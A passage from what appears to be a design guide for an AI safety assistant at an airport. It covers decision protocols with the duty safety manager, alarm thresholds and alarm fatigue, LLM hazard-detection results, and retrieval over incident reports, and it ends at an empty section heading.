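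Step 3 requires a written entry so that there is a record of the manager's rating to compare later. Step 5 is there because of the imaging study. If the manager entered 4C and the assistant shows 5C, the manager can keep 4C only after writing down why "occasional" fits the five reports better than "frequent".

### An AI-first protocol for approaching rain

At 15:40 on another day, the forecast changes. An aircraft is due at stand 14 in half an hour, and the manager is busy with a fuel spill elsewhere.

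| Time | Who acts | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:40 | Assistant | Reports that rain is likely at 16:00 and an aircraft is due at 16:10, and proposes holding tractors ten metres further back | May interrupt anything except an emergency call |
| 15:42 | Manager | Presses "seen" | This does not approve the proposal |
| 15:44 | Manager | Asks the stand supervisor by radio whether there is room for tractors to wait there | A check on something outside the assistant's data |
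| 15:46 | Manager | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal | Commitment point |
| 15:47 | Manager | Gives the instruction by radio, and the supervisor repeats it | The assistant may interrupt only if the forecast or arrival time changes |
| By 15:55 | Manager | Records the decision, the reason and when the measure ends | The exchange must end here, or the notice goes to the deputy |

Here the manager first commits to a view after seeing the recommendation, so anchoring is a real risk. The manager may consider whether ten metres is right without asking whether tractors need to be near the stand at all. Holter and El-Assady describe three degrees of guidance, which suggest a partial remedy. Prescribing guidance gives one recommendation, directing guidance ranks several options, and orienting guidance shows relevant options without comparing them. The assistant could orient the manager by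 listing two measures, waiting ten metres back or staying away until the aircraft has stopped, and leaving the choice open. Reading two options takes longer than reading one, but the manager has time at 15:40.

The company also needs a rule about which protocol applies. AI-first suits decisions due within the hour, provided the proposed measure adds protection and is easy to reverse. If the manager wrongly accepts a proposal to hold tractors back, the company loses a few minutes. Wrongly lifting a restriction could put a tractor in front of an aircraft, so proposals to lift restrictions should go through the human-first protocol even when people are in a hurry.

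Staff should have both protocols before they start using the assistant. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Horvitz (2007) argues that joint work depends on a common understanding of the goals and of what each side will contribute and when. A manager who does not know that the assistant withholds its rating until step 4 may take the missing rating as a sign that the risk is low.

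### Clarifying questions

An assistant sometimes has to ask a clarifying question before it can answer. If the manager types "any more tractor incidents this week?", "this week" could mean since Monday or in the last seven days. The assistant should ask which one the manager means only if the two readings give different answers. If both include the same single incident, it can report that incident and its date.

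When there is no time for a clarifying question, a broader answer may be safer than a guess. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the whole week and let the user choose. Similarly, the assistant can list every tractor incident from the last seven days with its date and let the manager pick out the relevant ones.

A clarifying question can contain advice. "Do you mean the arrivals procedure or the departures procedure?" only clarifies what the manager means, but "Shall I enter the likelihood as occasional?" also proposes a rating. Under the human-first protocol, the assistant may ask the first kind of question at any step, but the second only after the manager has committed.

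### Handing over an unfinished exchange

Suppose the shift ends between steps 4 and 5. The outgoing manager has entered 4C, the assistant has shown 5C, and nobody has decided between them. Handovers are a known weak point. Jiang and Arkin cite a man in Florida whose surgeons amputated the wrong leg after miscommunication during a handover, and note that errors at shift changes have contributed to disasters in other high-risk industries.

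A handover note can draw on two sources, both incomplete. The system log has exact times but contains only what software recorded. The outgoing manager knows what the supervisor said on the radio but may forget some of it. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, built software to combine the two. It splits the log and the worker's written report into separate facts, matches them, marks conflicts, removes outdated facts and records the source of each remaining fact. An LLM then writes the note from the result.

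They tested it on 13 cases from a computer game in which players ran errands for five patients and had to stop before finishing. Notes based on both sources preserved more useful information than notes based on either one. An LLM asked to summarize the same two sources preserved about as much but introduced substantially more misinformation. The researchers scored the notes against the true state of the game, and no second player took over, so the test does not show whether better notes lead to better work. The players' own reports also contained a good deal of strategy advice that the scoring did not count, which is a reason to keep the outgoing manager's words alongside any generated note.

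For stand 14, the note should list the open question, the measures now in force and when they end, the deadline for a decision and any conflict between the sources. If the log has the tractor restriction ending at 17:10 and the outgoing manager wrote that it still applies, the note should give both statements with their sources. The incoming manager can then phone the supervisor, whereas a summary with only one version would hide the conflict. The software in the experiment kept track of sources internally but did not include them in its final notes, so a company would have to ask for that feature.

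If the incoming manager reads the two first ratings, "4C" and "5C", before opening the reports, they see the answers before making their own assessment, and the exchange is no longer human-first. When time allows, the incoming manager should see the measures in force at once, but the earlier ratings only after entering their own. The outgoing manager remains the decision-maker until the incoming manager accepts that role by name in the log.

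### When an exchange stalls

When a user didn't answer a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and disappeared. That suits a calendar assistant, but a notice about a near miss should not disappear because the manager was on the radio. Silence should never count as consent. Each notice that needs a decision should have a named recipient, a time limit, a second recipient and a fallback agreed beforehand, for example that the supervisor keeps tractors behind the usual line until someone decides.

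Short replies are almost as ambiguous as silence. In Chu-Carroll and Brown's analysis, a pause at the end of a turn, or a word such as "okay" or "right", suggests that the speaker has nothing to add and the listener should take the lead. When the manager answers a proposal with "okay", the assistant may log an approval even if the manager only meant "I have read this". The AI-first protocol therefore has separate buttons for "seen" and "accept".

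The manager and the assistant can end up waiting for each other. The manager expects a warning if anything changes, while the assistant, set up as an oracle for that task, responds only when asked. The log then shows new reports arriving but no messages from either side. A fault can produce the same gap. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* points out that models of teamwork among software agents usually require an agent that can no longer do its part to notify the others. A crashed assistant cannot send that message, so a separate program should check that it is running and alert the manager if it stops.

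If notices are interrupting managers at busy times, managers will dismiss them within a second or two, mostly when several aircraft arrive together, or leave a form half finished just after a notice appears. Horvitz argues that an unwanted interruption does more harm the more deeply a person is absorbed in something else, so the system should need a stronger reason to speak. The company can hold routine notices until the arrivals are over and list the few that the system must show immediately, such as a report of a tractor inside the restraint area with an aircraft approaching.

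A manager can also keep questioning the assistant instead of making a decision. The log then shows many questions, often the same one reworded, and no new entry in the risk register. An LLM makes this easy because it will nearly always produce another answer. After ten minutes, say, or when the questions start to repeat, the screen should prompt the manager to decide now, pass the matter to a named person, or postpone it to a set time with an interim measure in force. The log should record postponement as a decision too, with the manager's name and a reason, because the tractors at stand 14 will keep moving in the meantime.

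## Building an informer: warnings that staff can use

An informer interrupts staff with warnings they did not ask for. If it sends too few, staff remain unaware of hazards they had no reason to ask about, and if it sends too many, they stop reading them. Chemical plants have struggled with this problem for decades, and much of their guidance on alarms also applies to a safety assistant.

### Choosing the events

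In the process industries, "rationalisation" is the review in which a company decides which alarms to keep. According to ISA, the automation society behind the alarm standard ISA-18.2, the review has to settle whether each alarm is needed, what value sets it off, what happens if it is ignored, what the operator should do, and what priority and class it has. Siemens applies a test from the standard to decide whether an alarm is needed, which is that there should be no alarm if the operator does not have to respond.

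An informer's warning can pass this test without becoming advice, provided the response is to check something and make a decision, not to carry out a fixed measure. For stand 14, the review might produce this list:

| Event | What the recipient has to do | Warn? |
|---|---|---|
| A report of a tractor in the restraint area, with an aircraft due within minutes | Check the area and decide what to do before the aircraft arrives | Yes, at once |
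| A new near-miss report about the stand | Read it and decide whether the present measures are enough | Yes, during the shift |
| Rain likely during an arrival | Decide whether the arrival needs extra measures | Yes, at least half an hour ahead |
| A tractor in the restraint area while crews load a parked aircraft | Nothing, because this is normal work | No |
| One more report this month than last | Nothing before the weekly review | No, put it in the weekly summary |

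A tractor in the restraint area appears twice because it is dangerous at some times and routine at others. Process engineers call a system "state-based alarming" if it switches alarms on and off according to what the plant is doing. In January 2018, a blowout and fire at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma killed five workers. According to the consultancy exida, the US Chemical Safety Board listed among the contributing factors the lack of state-based alarming, of rationalisation, and of an alarm philosophy (the written principles for a site's alarms).

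### Setting the threshold

The assistant will rarely be certain that a hazard exists, so the company has to decide how likely a hazard must be before a warning is worthwhile. Horvitz gives the rule behind LookOut's choice between helping and staying silent: act when the expected utility of acting exceeds that of doing nothing. With a hazard in place of the user's wish for help and a warning in place of the action, the comparison becomes:

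Expected utility of warning = p × u(warning, hazard) + (1 − p) × u(warning, no hazard)

Expected utility of silence = p × u(silence, hazard) + (1 − p) × u(silence, no hazard)

Here p is the probability of a hazard given the evidence, and each u is the value of one of the four possible outcomes. As p rises, warning becomes more attractive and silence less so. The threshold is the single probability at which the two are equally attractive.

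A company will find it easier to estimate costs. If it gives both correct outcomes a cost of zero, a needless warning a cost of N and a missed hazard a cost of M, the expected cost of warning is (1 − p) × N and that of silence is p × M. Setting them equal gives:

Threshold = N ÷ (N + M)

If a needless warning counts as 1 and a miss counts as 50, the system should warn when the chance of a hazard is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. For example, suppose 100 observations each have a 2% chance of being a hazard. Warning about all of them produces 98 needless warnings on average, for a total of 98, while staying silent produces two misses on average, for a total of 100.

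The harm from each kind of error depends on the situation. When several aircraft arrive together, a needless warning to the duty safety manager might do 5 units of harm instead of 1, which raises the threshold to about 9%. If an aircraft is minutes away and nobody else is likely to notice the hazard, a miss might do 200 units of harm, which lowers the threshold to about 0.5%.

Horvitz notes that designers or users may also set a threshold directly, but that any threshold implies a set of utilities. The company can work out those utilities and check whether it agrees with them. For example, a manager who wants warnings only above a 10% probability is treating a miss as just nine times as bad as a needless warning.

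LookOut could ask before acting, which created one threshold between silence and asking and another between asking and acting. An informer's middle option is to add the warning to a list that the manager reads when there is time. Suppose an entry carries a penalty of 0.1 if there is no hazard and 20 if there is one, because the manager may read it late. With the original penalties of 1 for a needless interruption and 50 for a missed hazard, the assistant should stay silent when the probability of a hazard is below about 0.3%, add to the list up to about 4%, and interrupt above that.

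All of this depends on p being roughly right. An LLM may attach "confidence: 0.9" to its answers, but those answers may not be correct 90% of the time. Before using a 2% threshold, the company should collect past cases to which the assistant assigned a probability of about 2% and count how many were real hazards. If the count is closer to 10 in 100, the threshold is far too high for the company's costs.

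### Why most warnings will be false

Suppose the assistant checks 10,000 observations a month, such as staff reports, radio notes and forecast updates, and 20 of them show a real hazard. It detects 90% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest. Staff then receive 18 true warnings and about 200 false ones, so only about 8% are true.

| False-alarm rate | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
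|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | about 200 | 8% |
| 1% | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 18 | about 20 | 47% |

The share is low because harmless observations outnumber hazards by 499 to one. Detecting more of the hazards would barely raise it. Even if the assistant found all 20, only 9% of its warnings would be true at the 2% false-alarm rate.

A vendor could correctly describe the assistant in the top row as 98% accurate, but software that never gave a warning would be 99.8% accurate on the same observations. A buyer should instead ask how many warnings to expect in a month and how many of them will be true.

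Warnings can be worth having even when only a low share of them are true. If a false warning costs 1 and a miss costs 50, the 200 false warnings and two misses cost 300 a month, whereas having no informer would mean 20 misses at a cost of 1,000. This assumes that staff follow up every true warning. If they follow up fewer than about 22% of them, and each false warning still costs 1, the company would be better off without the informer.

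The same weakness appears when the company sets the cost of a miss extremely high. At 10,000, the threshold drops to 0.01%, below the 0.2% chance that an average observation is a hazard. The assistant would then warn about nearly everything, and nobody would read the warnings. The formula treats every warning as a separate decision, although each needless one reduces the attention staff give to the next.

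### Alarm fatigue and alarm floods

Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms after too many that required no action. It reduces compliance, which is acting when a warning comes. A supervisor who has walked out to stand 14 eleven times for nothing has a reason to delay the twelfth walk. A missed hazard should instead reduce reliance, which is assuming that all is well when no warning comes. It gives the supervisor a reason to check even when the assistant has given no warning.

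The process industries measure the load on operators. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, takes its definitions from ISA-18.2 and from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of industrial equipment users. It defines an alarm flood as a rate greater than the operator can manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Emerson, a maker of control systems, publishes typical targets for one operator:

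| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | 1–2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms in a day | Fewer than 288 | More than 432 |
| Share of time in flood | Less than 1% | More than 5% |

According to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, such alarm-rate figures often come straight from the published standards, and many sites set their own action limits. A safety department should set its own limits well below these figures, because the duty safety manager has other work, whereas a control-room operator watches the plant full time. Even for operators, the magazine's *Facts at your Fingertips* describes ten alarms in ten minutes as manageable only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

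An informer can also meet a volume target while sending mostly false warnings. The one in the 2% example sends about seven warnings a day, far fewer than 288, but more than nine in ten are false. In *From managing to optimizing alarms*, Slaugenhaupt similarly tells plant engineers that effective alarms depend on the right choices rather than a specific number. Volume figures are more useful for catching bursts. If rain threatens fifteen stands at once, the assistant should send one message listing them, because fifteen separate messages would be a flood.

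*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested alarm handling on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The study analysed data from 87 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups. The first, the baseline group, had unfiltered alarms. The second had paper procedures and rationalised alarms, which made critical alarms easier to pick out. The third had rationalised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same as the third, plus an AI system that detected faults early and explained their consequences and the recovery steps. Participants dealt with three faults, the hardest of which set off an alarm flood while the reactor was close to overheating.

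In the flood, the estimated chance of success was 22% with unfiltered alarms and 52% with rationalised alarms and paper procedures. A direct comparison also found lower error rates with the rationalised alarms. The plant set off about the same number of alarms in both groups, so the gain probably came from making the important ones easier to find.

The number of alarms was the strongest predictor of error in one of two statistical models and the second strongest in the other. Operators who make mistakes also set off more alarms, so this link does not prove that alarms cause errors.

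The results for the AI system were mixed. On the two easier faults, the group that had it reacted faster and set off fewer alarms than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the flood, the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly. The AI group's estimated chance of success in the flood was 31% in one statistical model, third of the four groups, and 45% in the other, the best of the four. The group had 21 people, too few to tell which estimate is right.

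Amazu and colleagues did not vary how many alarms were false or how many faults triggered no alarm, so their results are evidence about the sorting and number of alarms. A company will have to learn from its own records how quickly its staff lose patience with false warnings.

### How well LLMs detect hazards

At an airport without a control tower, pilots announce their positions on a shared radio frequency. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could tell from these calls that something was wrong. The researchers built 100 scenarios for Half Moon Bay Airport in California, each with a weather report and a short radio transcript. GPT-4o wrote the transcripts from generated aircraft movements, and people with flying experience checked that the transcripts were plausible and the labels correct.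 The researchers used six scenarios as examples in the prompts and tested six LLMs on the other 94.

In the harder version of the task, the LLM chose among "nominal", "warning" and "hazard". A warning was a problem that pilots could still resolve with standard measures, and a hazard was an imminent collision or a serious conflict. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied for the highest accuracy, at 83%. Average delays ranged from about 2 seconds for GPT-4o to 7.5 seconds for Claude. These delays are short enough for a warning about rain in twenty minutes, but long when two aircraft are half a mile from the same runway.

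Most of the difficulty lay in judging how imminent a danger was. When the LLMs only had to separate "nominal" from "danger", the best accuracy was 97%. The errors in each model's best run on this easier task were very different:

| Model | False alarms in 31 nominal scenarios | Misses in 63 dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 2 | 1 |
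| GPT-4o | 0 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.4 gave many false warnings. In the three-way task, all three large commercial models most often erred by labeling a warning as a hazard. Darrell and colleagues consider this desirable in a safety advisor, but it is less desirable in daily use, because two-thirds of their scenarios were dangerous, while real operations are almost always uneventful. At GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate, the company with 10,000 observations a month would get 20 true warnings and about 3,200 false ones each month, or more than 100 false warnings a day.

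The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that raises no false alarms in 31 harmless cases could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. To be fairly sure that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Harmless cases are easy to collect, since an ordinary month at the airport produces thousands.

The scenarios were also synthetic and covered one airport, and the LLMs assessed complete transcripts rather than live traffic. Newer models will probably score better. They could still lean towards false alarms or towards misses, so the company should count the two separately for any model it considers.

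Koppel and colleagues (2024) tested a Virtual Risk Assistant in Estonian workplaces. It combined fixed rules with an LLM to assess ergonomic risks, and it also tended to assign higher hazard levels than people did. Evemy, who describes the trial, gives no figures and does not say whether the people or the software were more accurate. People who have worked beside a hazard for years may well underrate it. Before correcting such a bias, a company should have a few experienced assessors rate the same cases without seeing either set of ratings. The bias matters even if the informer never displays a rating, because an inflated severity raises the assumed harm from a missed hazard and so lowers the threshold for interrupting people.

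### Wording the message

A usable warning states what happened, where, how much time is left and where the information came from. For example, a warning might read, "Stand 14: driver reports a tractor inside the restraint area at 15:51. Aircraft due 15:58. No word yet from the supervisor." From the last sentence, the manager knows to call the supervisor. A link to the report lets the manager check the source.

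Small changes in wording turn this into advice:

| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Tractor reported in the restraint area, aircraft due in seven minutes" | Reports facts |
| "Stand 14 is not safe for arrival" | Gives a judgement that the manager should make |
| "High risk at stand 14" | Gives a risk rating |
| "Have you considered holding the tractors?" | Recommends a measure in the form of a question |
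| "Clear stand 14 now" | Gives an instruction |

In one scenario from the airport test, for example, two aircraft approach the same runway. The model's advisory first gives their positions, then tells one pilot to "go around immediately", meaning to abandon the landing and climb away. The prompt had asked for recommended actions where needed, but an LLM may also add them unasked, so the company's instructions to the assistant should explicitly rule out recommendations.

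When only seconds remain, a direct instruction may be the better message, since the recipient has no time to work out a response. A company that wants the assistant to give one should approve it as an unprompted advisor for that event.

A specific time, such as "seven minutes", shows the recipient why a warning is urgent. It is also harder to overuse than the label "urgent", which loses its force when half the messages carry it.

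### Recipients, acknowledgement and escalation

A warning should go to the person who can check the hazard or act on it in time. A warning about a tractor in the restraint area should go to the stand supervisor, with a copy to the duty safety manager. A warning about a new near-miss report should go only to the manager. If ten people receive the same warning, each can reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it, so the message should name one person as responsible and mark the others as copied for information.

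The recipient should acknowledge the warning, but an acknowledgement is weak evidence that they dealt with the problem. In the alarm flood, the group with rationalised alarms acknowledged more alarms than the baseline group and made fewer errors. The group with the AI system also acknowledged more than the group without it, but their errors did not differ significantly. The speed of people's first reaction also did not help either statistical model predict success. The log should therefore also have a field for what the recipient found or did, such as "supervisor confirms area clear".

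Escalation means passing an unanswered warning to someone else. The company can set the times by working backwards from the event. Suppose an aircraft is due at 16:10, the supervisor needs two minutes to move the tractors, and anyone who receives the warning needs three minutes to understand it and make a call. The warning must reach someone who responds by 16:05 at the latest:

| Time | If nobody has responded |
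|---|---|
| 15:57 | The warning goes to the duty safety manager |
| 16:01 | It goes to the deputy, with a note that the manager has not answered |
| 16:05 | The deputy's time is up, and the fallback in the manual applies |

The fallback has to be something people do without hearing from the assistant, because the assistant itself may have failed. Once the aircraft has parked, the assistant should close the warning with a short note giving the reason.

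### Silence is not clearance

In the 2% example, the assistant gives no warning for 9,782 of the 10,000 observations, and two of those are real hazards. An observation without a warning therefore has about a 0.02% chance of being a hazard, compared with 0.2% for all observations. That average is reassuring, but the manager still cannot tell whether stand 14 is one of the two exceptions. The figures also cover only what the assistant checked, so they leave out any hazard that nobody reported.

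The airport scenarios had the same kind of gap. Some aircraft had no working radio, so they appeared in the transcript only if another pilot mentioned them. Even an LLM that reads the transcript perfectly can miss an aircraft nobody has mentioned. A driver at stand 14 who doesn't file a report for fear of blame leaves a similar gap.

An assistant that seldom gives false alarms may mislead staff the most about the dangers it misses. In its best run, Mistral-7B was right every time it reported danger, but it missed nine of the 63 dangerous scenarios. Staff who saw only its warnings would notice no errors and might well start to trust its silence too, which is a form of automation bias.

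The assistant should therefore never send a message such as "stand 14 is clear". If the manager asks, it can reply that it has received no new reports about the stand since 13:00, that the last weather update came at 14:50, and that it does not monitor radio calls. A restriction should be lifted only after a positive check, such as a call to the supervisor.

### Reviewing the warnings

Once a month, a reviewer should sort the warnings of each type into true and needless ones and check how the recipients responded. The reviewer should judge each warning by the conditions when it was issued, not by the outcome. If the supervisor moved a tractor after a warning and the aircraft parked without incident, the warning was true, even though it may look like a false alarm in the records.

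Misses are harder to count. If a reviewer picks 500 of the 9,782 silent observations at random, the sample has about a 90% chance of containing neither of the two missed hazards. The reviewer will find more misses by starting with hazards found through audits, staff reports and damage records, and checking whether the assistant had data about each one but gave no warning.

When most warnings of one type prove needless, the company can raise the threshold, move the event to the quiet list or drop it. It should first read the needless warnings, because they often share a cause that is easy to remove. If half of them concern tractors beside parked aircraft, the assistant needs data on the aircraft's status. Raising the threshold instead would also hide real hazards.

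Even a small change to the prompt can invalidate earlier test results. In the airport test, Mistral-7B scored 0.92 out of 1 for detecting danger when the researchers asked it to reason step by step without examples, but only 0.09 when they added six worked examples to the same prompt. In the three-way task, the researchers found that its reasoning had often identified the hazard correctly, but the label it produced next did not reflect this. Staff who received only the label would have had no sign of the error, so tests have to cover the message that staff receive.

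## Building an oracle: answers from safety records and procedures

Suppose tomorrow's forecast has gusts of 40 knots, and the duty safety manager types, "What has gone wrong at stand 14 in high winds?" An informer would not have raised the subject, because nothing has happened yet. An oracle can answer from years of reports that nobody has time to reread, if its search finds the right ones.

An LLM is a poor source without access to the reports. In *Augmenting an Incident Dataset with ChatGPT*, Ricketts (2024) asked an early ChatGPT whether the Boeing 737 had ever had a fuel leak, and it replied that "the Boeing 737 has never had a fuel leak". After Ricketts connected it to 5,136 reports about the 737 from a US database of voluntary incident reports, it described two leaks. Today's LLMs can answer far more about the 737 without such reports, but their training did not cover local details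 such as those about stand 14.

Suppose the company has 2,600 reports going back to January 2023, and seven of them describe trouble at stand 14 in strong wind. A RAG system has to prepare the reports, search them, select some, and then either write an answer with source references or decline to answer. It can lose some of the seven reports at any of these steps.

### Preparing the reports

The company has to divide the archive into labeled passages before anyone can search it. It should keep each near-miss report whole, because half a report might mention the runaway container but not the wind. Procedures are too long to keep whole. Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, divided European drone rules by hand into one passage per article to avoid splitting any requirement. Singh, Hamilton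 and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot*, split machine manuals at their chapter headings and put the document, section title and page range in every file name, so that people could trace each passage to its source.

Labels can add information that a report leaves out. Three of the seven reports never mention wind, including one in which the driver wrote only that an empty container "rolled towards the aircraft". If the company labels every report with the recorded gust speed, a search for gusts above 30 knots will find this one too. Staff also use different names for the same stand, such as "bay 14" and "14L". Ricketts, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating an incident dataset with a question and answering language model*, had the same problem with reports that called drones "UAV", "UAS" and several other names. They suggest replacing these names with one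 term, after checking that this doesn't change the meaning. The company should also remove people's names, because the reports are confidential and the LLM may run on a supplier's computers.

Tables need special care because, as Immordino and colleagues warn, standard extraction tools often lose the link between a cell and its footnote. Suppose the manual's wind table allows container loading up to 40 knots, and a footnote lowers the limit to 30 for empty containers. If the footnote is lost, the oracle will give 40 knots for empty containers too. The manager might notice that the answer lacks a condition that experienced colleagues remember. The manager might also notice that no answer cites a report from before 2024, which could mean that the software failed to read the older scanned forms.

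### Searching

A keyword search looks for passages that share words with the question and gives more weight to rare words. A semantic search converts the question and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares their directions:

Similarity = (q · v) ÷ (|q| × |v|)

Here q is the question's vector and v is a passage's vector. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Comparing vectors lets a search for "high winds" find a report that contains "blowy" but not "high winds".

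Semantic search can be bad at identifiers. Li, Kerbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of RAG Methods for Conversational AI*, tested keyword and semantic search on 1,350 questions about flight data from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The best keyword method ranked the right record first for 87% of the questions and always had it in the top ten. A semantic method never ranked it first, and had it in the top 30 for only 12%. Li and colleagues think this is because most of the questions named a specific flight, time or ramp, so there was little meaning to interpret. Semantic search would probably also have trouble telling "stand 14" from "stand 15". But on manuals written in ordinary prose, Singh and colleagues found that keyword and semantic search both led to correct answers 77% of the time.

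The question about wind contains an identifier and a loose description, so answering it requires both rankings. Immordino and colleagues combine the two. They also include each passage's title twice when they compute its vector, because users often refer to sections by title.

A manager can spot an irrelevant report in the answer, such as one about stand 15, but cannot tell from the answer that the search missed a report. Immordino and colleagues cite evaluations in which many of the wrong or incomplete answers came from poor retrieval, not poor writing. The company should therefore test the search separately by choosing events that staff already know about and counting how many of the reports on those events the search finds.

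### Text, database or graph

Some questions are easier to answer from structured data than from text. In SQL RAG, an LLM translates the question into a query for a database of tables. In graph RAG of the kind used at Schiphol, it writes a query for a knowledge graph, which stores things such as flights and ramps together with the links between them. Li and colleagues compared both with ordinary text retrieval, using GPT-4:

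| Method | Correct on direct questions | Correct on questions that needed reasoning | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 84–85% | 9% | About 10% on ambiguous questions |
| SQL database | 81% | 6% | Fewer, but no rate given |
| Knowledge graph | 91% | 69% | Fewer, but no rate given |

The invented answers were mostly flight destinations that did not exist in the data. Questions that needed reasoning included the arrival time of a flight's connecting flight, which requires looking up one flight to find another. There were only about 30 reasoning questions, but the graph's lead on them is too large to be luck. Its lead on direct questions is less certain, because the scores are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 47 for the database and 43 for the graph, a gap of only five questions. The data was also old and static, whereas gates and times at a working airport change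 all day.

Graph search did badly in the factory study. Singh and colleagues built 24 versions of their chatbot, combining six search methods, two LLMs and two limits on the number of passages, and asked each version 60 questions about a collaborative robot. The two graph methods averaged 50% and 62%, the lowest of the six. This is probably because the factory study used a different kind of graph search from Schiphol's. At Schiphol, a query followed exact links between flights and ramps, while the factory software started from one passage of text and moved outward to related ones, which can bring in a lot of irrelevant material.

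The best factory version combined keyword search with GPT-5 mini and answered 52 of the 60 questions (87%) correctly, according to an LLM that compared each answer with a reference answer. It took about ten seconds per answer, which is fast enough for planning the next day's shift. Singh and colleagues do not intend it for urgent protective actions such as an emergency stop.

Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in the Skies*, built a much larger graph from 68,681 records of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. They report better accuracy than an LLM alone but give no figures, so their work shows that such a graph can be built but provides little evidence of how often the system's answers are right.

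In the stand 14 example, the stand number, date and gust speed belong in a database, where a query can filter them exactly. Text search can then work on the narratives in the matching records. A full graph would be worth the effort if managers often ask questions that link several records, such as whether the wind events began after the company bought a new type of container.

### Selecting the reports

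The software usually passes only the best-ranked passages to the LLM. Ricketts's system passed two, so ChatGPT answered that the 737 had leaked fuel "on two occasions". Ricketts points out that the true number is almost certainly higher. In the stand 14 example, if the software passes only five passages, the manager will probably read about five wind events instead of seven. One sign of this fault is that totals never exceed a fixed number, whatever the question.

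Singh and colleagues found that giving the model seven passages instead of three hardly changed accuracy (68% and 67%). That result does not apply to incident reports. One section of a manual may fully answer a question about a robot's safety modes, but answering "what has gone wrong?" requires every relevant report.

Questions with "most", "first" or "never" are the hardest, because one missing record can make the answer wrong. *CHATATC* (Abdulhak, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that answers questions about past ground delay programs, in which US traffic managers hold flights at their departure airports. The San Francisco version used the 500 records with the most words for that airport. It gave the highest maximum delay as 784 minutes, but a manual search found 1,444.

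The system should therefore count and rank using database queries over all the records. The LLM can describe the events, but the answer should include the database's total in a line such as "7 reports match, and this answer uses all 7".

### Writing the answer

An oracle can copy sentences from the reports or write new ones. Ricketts and colleagues tried both in a hazard identification exercise about a fictional surveillance drone. For the first, they trained a small language model on 117,694 UK military air safety reports and 760 safety questions with answers, and had it return the five best-matching sentences. For the second, they gave retrieved reports to ChatGPT 3.5.

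One question was how rodents could damage the drone's ground control station. The copied sentences mentioned that rabbits and rodents had damaged unprotected fibre-optic cables, which was useful and new to the participants, but they also included an irrelevant sentence about someone hitting a concrete pillar. ChatGPT's answer was much easier to read. It mentioned the chewed pipes from the reports, then added that rodents might nest in the equipment, corrode components with urine or block the cooling, but it didn't link these possibilities to any report.

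The participants preferred ChatGPT's answers for identifying hazards, where extra possibilities are welcome, but nobody counted how many of its statements were correct. The duty safety manager has asked what has already gone wrong, so a plausible addition is an error, even if it would be worth discussing elsewhere. The manager may be able to recognise such additions by words like "may" and "could" in an answer about past events. Copied sentences are also the same each time the same question is asked, which helps anyone who later has to reconstruct a decision.

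The manager should also decide when to ask the system. Some participants worried that reading old incidents would replace their own thinking, so Ricketts and colleagues suggest using the system after people have finished their own questions. For example, the manager could spend five minutes listing what might blow around at stand 14 before looking up past incidents there.

### Checking the source references

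A reference is useful only if the source exists, contains the quoted words and supports the claim. Ordinary software can check the first two, and it should, because an LLM can misquote even text it has been given. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (November 2026), Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues asked a small LLM to extract hazards, human factors, consequences and other items from 300 US accident narratives and support each with a quotation. When the prompt included worked examples from similar narratives, only 59% of the quotations appeared word for word in the narrative.

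The same small LLM was very poor at working out what had led to what. Its best F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missing items, was 7%. A larger model scored 35% on 35 of the narratives. Companies can run small models on their own computers to keep reports private, but they should test the models on their own reports first.

Nanyonga and colleagues stress that even a word-for-word quotation may not support the claim beside it. Suppose the oracle answers that wind blew a container across stand 14 and quotes "gusts of 38 knots". The report does contain those words, but two lines later the driver wrote that the container's brake was off and that it had started to roll when a tractor bumped it. Unless the manager sees the surrounding lines as well as the quotation, he or she will blame the wind and not ask about brakes.

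### Declining to answer

If the search finds nothing relevant, the oracle should decline to answer. Immordino and colleagues call the LLM only after the search and restrict it to the retrieved passages. They also tried discarding passages whose similarity score was below a threshold. The LLM will write answers from irrelevant reports if the threshold is too low, and the oracle will decline even when the evidence exists if it is too high.

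An example from Iyengar and colleagues shows how a false refusal can happen. Someone asked for two accidents involving Boeing aircraft at Los Angeles. The database query specified the manufacturer and airport and returned two accidents. But the results passed to the LLM had no manufacturer column and listed the location as "N/A", so the LLM replied that it had no data on Boeing flights there. The screen also showed the query and the two records, so an attentive user could have caught the error.

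To test when its chatbot refuses to answer, the company should include some questions whose answers are missing from its records among those whose answers are there. Singh and colleagues wrote all their questions from manuals that contained the answers, so their 87% result doesn't show how the chatbot they tested behaves when the answer is missing.

### "No incident found"

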